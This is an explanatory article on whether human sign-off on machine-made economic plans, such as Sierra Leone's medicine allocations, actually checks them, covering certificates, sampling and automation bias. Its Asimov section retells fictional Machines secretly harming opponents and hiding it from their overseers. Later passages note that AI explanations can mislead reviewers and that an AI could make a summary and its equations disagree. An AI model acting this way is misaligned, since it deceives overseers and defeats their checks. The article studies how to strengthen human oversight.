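# Human approval of machine-made economic plans that are too complex to evaluate

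## What approving a machine-made economic plan involves

An economic plan is a set of instructions that assigns resources, production or payments across many people, firms or places. Governments and companies have long drawn up such plans by hand or in spreadsheets. They can also use an optimiser, a program that searches for the plan that scores highest on a stated goal within stated limits. Some optimisers are classical mathematical solvers, others are AI systems, and many combine the two. An optimiser's plan often takes effect only when an authorised person signs it.

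A reviewer examines a machine-made economic plan and an approver signs it, though one person may do both. The plan can contain more numbers, and more connections between them, than either could work through, so the approver may be unable to evaluate it. Critics claim that the signature then stops being a check on the machine, although the law and the public may still treat it as one. Whether the critics are right depends on the plan, the reviewers and the institutions involved.

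### An everyday case: medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children. Most of the supply is donated and varies considerably, and the National Medical Supplies Agency has to divide it every quarter. Until 2023 the agency relied on an Excel tool, but district managers often thought its figures were wrong and changed them by hand. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, by Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, describes the optimiser that replaced the Excel tool and allocates each product directly to 1,058 health facilities.

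The objective is the quantity that an optimiser has to make as large or as small as possible. Here it is the expected number of patients whom facilities turn away for lack of stock. A constraint is a limit that the plan must respect, and here the main one is the national stock of the product. For a single product, the optimiser chooses the quantities $a_n$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n \max(\Xi_n - a_n - s_n,\ 0)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_n a_n \le b,$$

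where $a_n$ is what facility $n$ receives, $s_n$ is what it already has, $\Xi_n$ is the uncertain demand there and $b$ is the stock available.

The quality of the plan then depends on its input data, because the system has to forecast next quarter's demand. It bases the forecast on past consumption, with an average of only 28 reliable data points for each pairing of product and facility. It fills the gaps with patterns from other facilities and with population estimates from census and satellite data.

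A simple example shows how a plan can be optimal for its forecast but wrong in practice. Two clinics have no stock and must share 100 treatments. The forecast is 80 patients at the first clinic and 40 at the second, so a plan that sends 80 treatments to the first and 20 to the second turns away 20 people, the fewest possible. If true demand turns out to be 50 and 70, the same plan leaves 30 treatments unused at the first clinic and turns away 50 people at the second. In both cases the arithmetic is correct, the plan stays within the supply, and the approver signs the same page.

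People also choose the plan's objective, and the finished allocation table does not show that choice or the reasons for it. Chung and colleagues point out that an optimiser with the seemingly sensible goal of reducing the number of stockouts could send nothing to a few busy facilities in order to keep all the others full. In *Behind the Paper*, an essay on the same project, the researchers recall being unsure whether to favour rural clinics or larger facilities. Field visits helped them decide by showing that small clinics were often unreliable or closed and that patients travelled to the larger ones.

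Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low-Cost AI* reports that the system now covers more than 70 products. A quarterly plan for 70 products at 1,058 facilities is small by the standards of a national economy, but it contains up to 74,000 quantities. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need over 200 hours, and ten seconds is too short to learn anything about a clinic's need for oxytocin.

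### Nominal and effective approval

Approval of a plan is effective if the approver is clearly less likely to sign off on a faulty plan than on a sound one, and nominal if they would sign off either way.

"Faulty" has to cover political errors as well as administrative ones. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, defines administrative errors as problems such as poor data or calibration, and political errors as cases where officials never properly decided how to weigh equity against efficiency or which communities come first. An approver might catch one kind and miss the other, so the same person's approval can be effective against a plan that sends a district nothing but nominal against a plan with a skewed forecast.

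Approval lowers the risk of a faulty plan only if the approver signs faulty plans at a lower rate than sound ones. Suppose that one plan in ten is faulty. If an approver signs 98% of sound plans and 98% of faulty ones, a signed plan still has a 10% chance of being faulty. If the approver signs 95% of sound plans and 30% of faulty ones, that chance falls to about 3.4%. An approver who rejects four plans in ten at random looks strict, but the chance stays at 10%.

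Good results do not show whether managers evaluated the plans they approved. In the Sierra Leone pilot, which covered five districts, Chung and colleagues estimate that consumption of the medicines rose by 19% with no change in supply, so the plans were probably good, and better than the old spreadsheet's. Managers could override the optimiser, but the allocations followed its figures closely (89% to 100%, depending on the district), and after the national rollout every district reported full compliance. The managers may have checked the plans carefully and found nothing to correct, or they may have stopped checking, and the researchers did not test what they would do with a bad plan. The departures from the plans during the pilot are little evidence of checking, because Chung and colleagues think they probably came from logistical and communication problems rather than disagreement.

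### The argument in premises

The case against relying on the signature runs as follows.

1. The plan exceeds what the reviewer can evaluate with the time and knowledge available.
2. The reviewer has no independent evidence about whether the plan is sound.
3. Refusing the plan is costly for the reviewer, and signing it is cheap.
4. So the reviewer signs at about the same rate whether the plan is sound or faulty, and the signature carries little information.

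The argument rests mainly on premises 1 and 2. If reviewers can find no difference between a sound plan and a faulty one, they will sign both at the same rate, however conscientious they are. Premise 3 explains why that rate is near 100%. It also covers reviewers who have a vague suspicion but would need much more than that to justify holding up a delivery.

All three premises are empirical, and any of them could be false of a particular plan. Premise 1 is probably the most likely to fail, because checking a plan can be far easier than finding it. For example, adding up one column shows whether a plan hands out more medicine than exists. If equally simple checks catch the faults that matter, the premise is false. Premise 2 fails wherever somebody supplies evidence from outside the optimiser, such as a clinic's own patient count or a rival forecast. Premise 3 depends on the institution, because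 an agency that can fall back on last quarter's allocation can realistically refuse a new plan. An auditor can also test the conclusion directly by planting an error in a plan and seeing whether the reviewer stops it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence for the premises from a related setting, the supervision of AI agents (programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little instruction). The paper describes agents that produce material faster than a person can meaningfully review it, and users who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. It adds that long use of automation weakens the skills that supervision needs, and that supervisors are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. However, it is a position paper, and some of its most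 direct evidence concerns software developers. An official who receives one table a quarter may never get tired of approving requests in the same way. The loss of skill seems more likely to affect economic planning, because a manager who no longer works out allocations by hand has fewer chances to learn what an odd one looks like.

The Sierra Leone case is ambiguous on premise 3. Chung told Knowledge at Wharton that local officials had worried the tool might leave them responsible if something went wrong. Fear of blame could lead an official to refuse a doubtful plan. It could equally lead an official to follow the machine as the safer choice, since an official who overrides it and is wrong has nobody to share the blame with.

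### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov described an early version of the problem in "The Evitable Conflict", a short story published in June 1950. In 2052, four great computers, the Machines, run the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, learns of inefficiencies that ought not to occur. He consults the four regional Vice Co-ordinators and notices that the losses have fallen on people and companies with ties to the Society for Humanity, a movement hostile to the Machines. He concludes that the Society's members are disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit the Machines, and he proposes to suppress the Society.

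Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, has another explanation. The Machines work under a law that forbids them to harm a human being, and she thinks they have extended it to humanity as a whole. She believes they are deliberately inflicting small losses on their opponents so that they can keep looking after everybody else, and are hiding this to avoid resistance.

The same figures could result from a miscalculation, human sabotage or a deliberate policy, and the people nominally in charge cannot tell which. Calvin has not inspected the calculation either, but reasons from what the Machines were built to do. If she is right, the position is worse than premise 2 describes, because the optimiser is also shaping the evidence people would use to judge it. With present-day plans, a mistaken demand forecast can be enough to mislead a reviewer, even if the optimiser has no hidden purpose.

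Calvin consoles Byerley by telling him that humanity never controlled its own future, which was always subject to economic and environmental forces. This raises a fair objection to holding the machine's plan to a higher standard, because a minister who signs a budget written by civil servants cannot evaluate all of it either. One answer is that the minister can usually question the people who wrote the budget, each of whom knows some part of it at first hand. Even so, the test of effective approval applies to human-made plans too, and a signature on one may fail it.

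### The case for keeping a human final decision

Someone can accept most of this and still want a person to sign off on the plan. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) use the term "human sovereignty" for an arrangement in which machines may do much of the work but people remain responsible for the goals, the normative limits, the handling of exceptions and the final override. They argue that a system nobody can audit, contest or override may be efficient in a narrow sense but fragile as an institution.

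One reason to require human approval is to make someone responsible for the plan. When a plan does harm, the people who suffer need a named official who must answer for it, and a program cannot resign or appear before a court. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, warn that governments that adopt autonomous decision-making for efficiency are in effect giving up that accountability.

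Approval also gives a person the power to veto the plan. Rare use is not evidence that the veto is useless, since an approver who receives sound plans should seldom refuse them. The veto may matter most when something happens that the optimiser's data doesn't cover. Knowledge at Wharton lists an attempted coup, a disease outbreak and a widespread power cut among the shocks to Sierra Leone's medical supply, and a district manager may well hear about such an event before it appears in any database. The people who build an optimiser may also take more care if they know that somebody can reject its plan.

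These are good reasons to keep the signature, but weaker reasons to rely on it. A veto protects people only if its holder would recognise when to use it, and by premises 1 and 2 the holder would not. Making someone responsible for a plan they cannot evaluate settles whom to blame but does nothing to prevent the harm. One can consistently hold that a person should always sign and that, until somebody has tested the approval, nobody should treat the signature as evidence that the plan is sound. An agency that mistakes reasons for requiring a signature for reasons to rely on it may drop its other checks because a human approves everything at the end.

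### Where things stand in late 2026

Machine-made plans are already subject to human approval in some little-noticed areas. Electricity dispatch, in which an optimiser selects the power stations that will run, is a long-standing example, and the allocation of medicine in Sierra Leone is a much newer one. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Hamsa Bastani, one of the Sierra Leone system's designers, as saying that local officials "always retain final say and can override recommendations".

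On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *World's First* that within two years "50% of government sectors, services, and operations will run on Agentic AI". He described AI as an "executive partner" that "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The agents' work would include redesigning government policies and procedures. He said the government would measure performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI.

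Later statements leave people a larger role. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report on an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials, quotes Huda Al Hashimi's formula "Human leads, AI enables". The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes the target as a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures. AI can support a government without running it. Mohamed Roushdy, a chief information officer at a finance company, made the same distinction in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thought 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, but that trust, governance and accountability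 were still holding back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

The targets may matter more than the slogans to anyone who has to approve such work. The November strategy aims to at least halve the time government takes to carry out operations and develop strategies. This target creates the pressure described in premise 3, because every refusal counts against officials whose ministry is responsible for speed of adoption and who have half as long to produce a strategy. The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, which could counter that pressure if somebody measures accuracy independently of the system that produced the output.

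These announcements concern the government's own services, procedures and policy work, and none describes an AI system that plans the country's economy. Elsewhere the evidence is indirect. Santoro wrote in March 2026 that public administration had not yet fully adopted the integrated systems that large companies use to coordinate finance, logistics, procurement and staffing. Gondauri and Batiashvili say that the "agentic economy" is not yet complete and that their data do not measure full delegation to machines. Neither work is a survey of governments, so neither can rule out unreported cases. But none of these governments or researchers reports a minister approving an economy-wide plan from an AI system, so the evidence on how such approval would work has to come from smaller plans and older ones.

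## Working out which parts of the plan can be checked

Simple checks, such as adding up a column, stay easy however large the plan is. For a large class of plans, the optimiser can also supply a short proof that no other plan would have done better. Without such a proof, this seems much harder to establish, because it is a claim about every possible plan and the reviewer has seen only one.

### A small plan and its certificate

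The class consists of the plans that linear programming can produce. Linear programming is a method for maximizing or minimizing an objective when the objective and the constraints are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. In a linear model, ten units of a product use exactly ten times as much steel as one unit and are worth ten times as much.

Suppose that a factory makes two products, in quantities $x$ and $y$. A unit of the first is worth 5 and takes 6 units of steel and 1 of labour. A unit of the second is worth 4 and takes 4 of steel and 2 of labour. The factory has 24 units of steel and 6 of labour, so the optimiser has to

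$$\text{maximise } 5x + 4y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6x + 4y \le 24, \quad x + 2y \le 6, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

It proposes $x = 3$ and $y = 1.5$, a plan worth 21. It also supplies an optimality certificate, which is short evidence that anyone can use to confirm that no better plan exists within the model. Here the certificate consists of two shadow prices, 0.75 for steel and 0.5 for labour. A resource's shadow price is how much the objective would improve if one more unit of it were available. With 25 units of steel, for example, the best plan would be worth 21.75.

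The reviewer can check the plan and its certificate in four steps.

1. The plan stays within its limits. It uses $6 \times 3 + 4 \times 1.5 = 24$ units of steel and $3 + 2 \times 1.5 = 6$ of labour.
2. The plan is worth what the optimiser claims, since $5 \times 3 + 4 \times 1.5 = 21$.
3. At the shadow prices, neither product is worth more than the resources it uses. The first uses resources costing $6 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.5 = 5$ and is worth 5. The second uses resources costing $4 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4$ and is worth 4.
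4. At the same prices, the factory's whole stock of steel and labour costs $24 \times 0.75 + 6 \times 0.5 = 21$.

Whatever the factory makes, then, its products are worth no more than the resources that go into them, and it has only 21 worth of resources. In symbols,

$$5x + 4y = 0.75(6x + 4y) + 0.5(x + 2y) \le 0.75 \times 24 + 0.5 \times 6 = 21.$$

This holds for every plan within the limits, including plans that nobody has thought of. The proposed plan reaches 21, so nothing beats it.

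The reviewer doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the prices, because wrong prices can't make a bad plan pass, though they can fail to prove that a good plan is optimal. If both resources were priced at 0.5, step 3 would fail, because the first product would be worth 5 but use resources costing only 3.5. Prices of 1 for steel and 0 for labour would pass step 3, but the stock would then cost 24, so the reviewer could conclude only that no plan is worth more than 24.

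Finding the right prices is itself a linear programme, called the dual of the original. Its solution is the set of prices that makes the stock as cheap as possible while still covering the value of each product. By the duality theorem, whenever a linear programme has a best plan, the dual has prices at which the stock is worth exactly as much as the plan. A certificate therefore exists for every best plan, and an agency that buys a linear optimiser can always ask the supplier for it.

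Checking a plan takes little computation because it uses each figure in the data only about twice. A plan for 10,000 products that each use ten resources involves 100,000 such figures, so the check takes roughly 200,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Finding the best plan requires a search, because that plan lies at a corner where several limits meet, and with 50 products and 50 resources there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose which limits those are. Good solvers skip nearly all of them, but they still have to solve large systems of equations repeatedly, and few reviewers could inspect the software. A checking program might take a page of code, and the agency can ask somebody unconnected with the supplier to write it.

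### Kantorovich's break-even test

The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in 1939 to organise production. He called shadow prices "objectively determined valuations". In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) restates Kantorovich's theorem for an imagined economy in which no human takes part in production or management.

In McAllester's model, each production process $k$ consumes some commodities and produces others. Consumers pay a market price $p_i$ for commodity $i$. Commodities that never reach consumers have no market price, so the model sets $p_i$ to zero for them and gives them a shadow price $\lambda_i$ instead. A plan is optimal, in a sense that needs some care, exactly when shadow prices exist such that

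$$\sum_i (p_i + \lambda_i)(\text{Out}_{k,i} - \text{In}_{k,i}) \;\; \begin{cases} = 0 & \text{for every process that runs} \\ \le 0 & \text{for every idle process.} \end{cases}$$

In words, every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Both products in the factory example break even. Suppose the factory could also make a third product, worth 3, from 2 units of steel and 4 of labour. Its resources would cost 3.5, so each unit would lose 0.5 and the plan is right to leave it out. The manager of each process needs only the price list and that process's recipe to run this test. Some methods of dividing a plan into parts depend on managers being able to do so.

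In McAllester's economy, a plan can pass the test without being optimal, because the prices consumers pay change with the quantities on offer, which makes the model nonlinear. Passing shows only that no small change would improve the plan, and a very different plan might be much better. Commodities without a market price also cause a problem. If every engine goes into a car, consumers never get the chance to buy an engine alone, so the engine's market price in the model is zero. The plan could pass the test even if people would have paid well for engines. So an approver who receives a list of shadow prices should ask whether the model behind it is linear, because if it isn't, the list may prove much less than it appears to.

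### What the certificate leaves out

Suppose each unit of the factory's first product does harm worth 4, perhaps by polluting a river, and the objective leaves this harm out. The true value of a plan is then $5x + 4y - 4x$, or $x + 4y$. The certified plan is worth $3 + 4 \times 1.5 = 9$. Making none of the first product and 3 units of the second is worth 12 and leaves half the steel unused.

The certificate is still correct, because no plan scores more than 21 on the objective the optimiser used. The true objective has its own certificate, with prices of 0 for steel and 2 for labour, and checking it takes the same four steps. But someone has to know about the river before anyone can write the objective that includes it, and they can't learn about it by repeating the arithmetic.

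The objective in McAllester's economy, consumption weighted by market price, does not account for fairness. He compares it to a democracy in which people vote by buying things and points out that the rich then have more votes than the poor, but he sets fairness aside to concentrate on the theorem. A certificate for that objective would therefore be valid even if the poor did not have enough to eat.

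The certificate also can't detect false input data, like the wrong forecast for the two clinics. If the steelworks reports a full warehouse when half the steel has rusted, the shadow prices will still fit the plan, because both are calculated from the same false figure.

Shadow prices can help a reviewer decide which figures to verify. In the example, overstating the steel by one unit overstates the value of the best plan by 0.75, while the same mistake about labour overstates it by 0.5. A reviewer with one day could count the resource for which a plausible error would most distort the plan's estimated value. This works only for fairly small errors. A shadow price of zero usually means that the plan leaves some of the resource unused, but the resource may actually be short if the model overstates the stock. Harms and shortages that the model omits have no shadow price.

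### Plans with yes-or-no choices

Many plans include all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to open a clinic or close a railway line. If $x$ and $y$ have to be whole numbers in the factory example, the best plan becomes $x = 4$ and $y = 0$, worth 20. The old shadow prices still prove that no plan can be worth more than 21, but that limit is now higher than the value of the best plan.

The optimality gap is the difference between a plan's score and the best score that no one has ruled out. Here it is 1, or 5% of the plan's value, so the best possible plan would score at most 5% higher. The real shortfall may be smaller than the gap, and here it is zero.

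Closing the gap requires a proof that no whole-number plan is worth 21. That is easy here, because the only whole-number combination worth exactly 21, $x = 1$ and $y = 4$, needs 9 units of labour. For larger plans, a solver usually splits the problem. It finds one bound assuming that a certain clinic opens and another assuming that it stays shut, then splits again wherever a bound is too loose. The full list of branches and bounds is a valid certificate, but it can double in length with every choice, so thirty yes-or-no choices can produce over a billion branches. Solvers often discard most branches early, so many real plans have a manageable proof, but no known kind of certificate is sure to stay short for every plan with yes-or-no choices.

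Recent progress in mathematics may let computers solve such problems faster. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm could solve a certain hard problem. Even if the disproof is correct, a faster algorithm would not by itself provide short certificates.

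Even when the gap is small, the plans within it can differ in important ways. In the whole-number example, the best plan makes none of the second product, but making 3 units of the first product and 1 of the second is worth 19, only 5% less. If the second product were a medicine that some patients couldn't live without, the difference in score would hardly matter. A reviewer who sees a gap of 1% could ask for several other plans that score within 1% of the proposed one and compare who loses out under each.

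### Plans that come without a proof

A learned system, such as a neural network trained on past plans, may produce an allocation directly, without computing shadow prices or bounds. Reviewers may then receive only the plan and perhaps a fluent explanation. The explanation is not a certificate, because no simple procedure would reject it if the plan were bad.

The reviewer can still add up the columns. If somebody has written down the objective and the constraints, a classical solver can also supply a bound afterwards, because steps 3 and 4 of the check don't depend on where the plan came from. For example, if a learned system proposed $x = 2$ and $y = 2$ for the factory, a plan worth 18, the prices of 0.75 and 0.5 would show that it falls at most 3 short of the best plan. The solver can't supply a bound when the system worked from a general instruction, such as "distribute the medicine fairly",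 that nobody turned into a formula.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 gave reviewers a mixture of work with and without checkable proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It had been more selective in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* after its staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean, and it took responsibility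 for their correctness.

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Infobae also cites Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about errors in the proofs without a Lean version, which were more than half.

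Even these expert reviewers could not quickly settle whether the unformalised results were right. Officials reviewing an economic plan would probably have less expertise and a firmer deadline. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Similarly, if the supplier of a plan marks which parts come with a certificate, reviewers can spend their time on the rest.

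### Proofs about a different document

A machine-checked proof covers only the formal version of a claim, which may differ from the version people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a written proof of this fact that wrongly factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead produced a proof with the correct roots, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who heard only that the proof had passed in Lean might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

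Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

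The approver of an economic plan signs a document with tables, maps and a summary, but the certificate covers a file of equations. If the summary states that every village will have a clinic within ten kilometres, and the equations only require one within fifteen, the certificate can be valid even though the summary is false. An AI system that writes both the summary and the equations could introduce this mismatch without anyone noticing.

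Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating ordinary mathematical writing faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. Their result covers every possible ambiguity, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular plan whose promises are stated in plain numbers. For each promise in the summary, a reviewer can ask the supplier to point to the constraint that enforces it, which is tedious but needs no knowledge of optimisation.

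A proof can also be correct without helping anyone understand the result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes mathematicians who believed that the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it. That matters a lot to mathematicians, who want to know why a result is true. An approver may not need to know why a plan is optimal, but does need to know what it will do and to whom, which a list of shadow prices doesn't show.

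### Whether the reviewer can get the data

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is always scattered among many people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other. A foreman knows which machine fails in damp weather. A customer may not know how much a faster delivery is worth to her until she has to choose whether to pay for it. Hayek's objection was to central planning, but it applies equally to reviewing a plan. To tell a true input from a false one, a reviewer needs some of the knowledge that, on Hayek's account, the planner never received.

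Robson and Tosi restate the objection for present-day AI in *AI and Political Economy*. They say that AI systems lack economic information in the right amounts, of the right kinds and at the right times, and suggest that they always will. They argue that knowing about basic human needs would not be enough for a planner, because even the value of water depends on what people would give up to get it. They add that AI systems are becoming economic actors themselves, so a planning system would have to predict other AI systems that are trying to predict it.

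Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, takes the other side, although he calls Hayek's argument "still very valid". He thinks it is much weaker for things like food, shelter, electricity and health care, because most people share these priorities and their consumption changes fairly slowly. He proposes to collect the missing knowledge every day. Citizens would report what they need now and expect to need later. Managers would report how their inputs depend on their output, by answering questions such as how much milk they need to make one pound of cheese, and then two. The optimiser would draw up a new plan every night. Samothrakis wants to take only some necessities out of the market.

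Samothrakis also claims that it would be "trivial" to plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. This claim about computing doesn't answer Hayek's objection, which is about whether the reports would contain the right information. Samothrakis assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating, so his proposal does not deal with a manager who exaggerates how much milk the cheese needs.

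Samothrakis seems closer to right about plans of limited scope. Robson and Tosi say that an AI planner would have to track or model the relevant thoughts of everyone in the global economy, but a useful plan for a few necessities requires far less. The Sierra Leone system seems to have managed with sparse data. Even when a planner does well with incomplete data, though, a reviewer can still have no way to tell which figures are wrong. Daily planning could make that worse, since the reviewer would have 365 sets of inputs to check each year.

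Daily planning would also produce a record of forecasts and results. A reviewer could compare last month's forecasts with what people used, and this would be independent evidence as long as someone other than the optimiser's operator recorded the results. Hayek's argument also suggests asking people with local knowledge. A nurse may know at once that 80 treatments is far too many for her clinic, even if nobody in the capital could tell. A central reviewer who cannot judge a line of the plan can often phone someone who can, but this takes time.

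### How much a random sample can find

Suppose that a plan has 1,000,000 lines, of which 100 are harmful, and that the reviewer checks 500 lines at random. Suppose also that the reviewer always recognises a harmful line on seeing it. The chance that the sample misses all 100 is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{500}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.95,$$

so the reviewer finds at least one only about 5% of the time. For a 95% chance, the sample size $n$ has to satisfy $(1 - n/1{,}000{,}000)^{100} = 0.05$, which gives about 29,500 lines. At five minutes a line, that is some 2,460 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

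The result depends heavily on how common the faults are.

| Harmful lines in 1,000,000 | Chance that 500 random checks find at least one | Lines needed for a 95% chance | Hours at five minutes a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 29,500 | 2,460 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 300 | 25 |

A sample of 500 is therefore quite good at catching a widespread mistake, such as a program that confuses boxes with single tablets in every delivery to a large district, but poor at catching rare ones. If all 500 lines are sound, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6,000 lines in the whole plan are harmful. A reviewer who recognises only half of the harmful lines has to check twice as many lines to be equally confident.

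A reviewer who knows where to look can do much better. If all 100 harmful lines are among the 10,000 that changed most since the last plan, checking 295 of those at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, in about 25 hours. But the harmful lines could easily be elsewhere. For example, if an epidemic has reached a district and the plan sends it the same supplies as last quarter, that line is harmful because it did not change.

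Some faults lie in combinations of lines, so a reviewer could read all 1,000,000 lines one at a time and still miss them. One line might close a depot for repairs in March because the neighbouring depot can cover for it, while another closes the neighbouring depot in March for the same reason. Each depot's manager would confirm that their own line is reasonable. Checking every pair of lines would take about 500 billion comparisons.

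A program can check the whole plan for a danger in seconds if someone has thought of it beforehand and written a rule against it, such as one that forbids two neighbouring depots from closing at the same time. Reviewers may therefore find more faults by asking depot managers, nurses and drivers which combinations of decisions would cause trouble than by reading more lines of the plan. Neither the program nor a reading of sample lines is likely to catch a combination that none of them mentioned.

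## Why reviewers accept plans they have not checked

Reviewers also miss faults they could have found. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, which began with simulated cockpits and now cover AI systems that give reasons for their answers.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a usually correct computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers without the computer were better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments (errors of commission).

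An approver can make both errors with an economic plan. If an epidemic reaches a district and the optimiser gives no warning, approving the usual supplies is an error of omission. If a nurse has written that she needs 50 treatments, approving 80 because the plan lists 80 is an error of commission.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that both experts and novices are prone to automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, which would be the case for an official with twenty other files to clear.

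### Which errors reviewers catch

A much larger experiment, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite in the *International AI Safety Report*, measured how often people catch different kinds of errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it. In fact, the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some wrong on purpose.

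The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One figure was correct, but recognizing this required understanding two ways of counting purchased electricity, and only 21% of the workers judged it correctly.

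Every worker saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't separate deference to the AI from the difficulty of the task, and either could explain the 31% equally well. The distinction matters because a reason to look harder may help reviewers who defer, but it won't help those who don't understand the rule. The most important faults in an economic plan, such as an objective that leaves out river pollution, are more like the broken rules than the swapped digits.

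### What a written explanation adds

An approver who can't evaluate a plan may ask the supplier to have the AI explain it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how such explanations affect reviewers. In the study, 72 experts and 156 students screened 48 entries in a health competition held by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. They had two and a half minutes to pass or fail each entry. They judged some entries without AI help, some with only a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and written reasons. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the AI's.

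| The AI's recommendation | Screeners alone | With a bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. The AI's reasons added only two points overall, but more when it advised rejection. They had the largest effect on matters of opinion, such as whether an entry was good enough to deserve a judge's time, where screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often with reasons than without. Experts and students responded similarly.

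Agreeing with the AI more often improves decisions if the AI is usually right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study with 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the AI gave written reasons, but that the reasons did not improve their decisions further. The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and that the written reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

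Experiments on other tasks give similar results. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which doctors and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer lowered the lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, or by 21.1% if the answer came with a written explanation. Bad explanations misled doctors less, but good explanations did not make doctors significantly more accurate than the answer alone did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports no meaningful gain in accuracy from explanations. Its exploratory results suggest that more persuasive explanations may have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

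Explanations can also lead reviewers to neglect what they already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people who saw an AI's reasoning trusted it too much and made less use of information that only they had. A district manager who has heard about a power cut might therefore be less likely to take it into account after reading a fluent explanation of the demand forecast.

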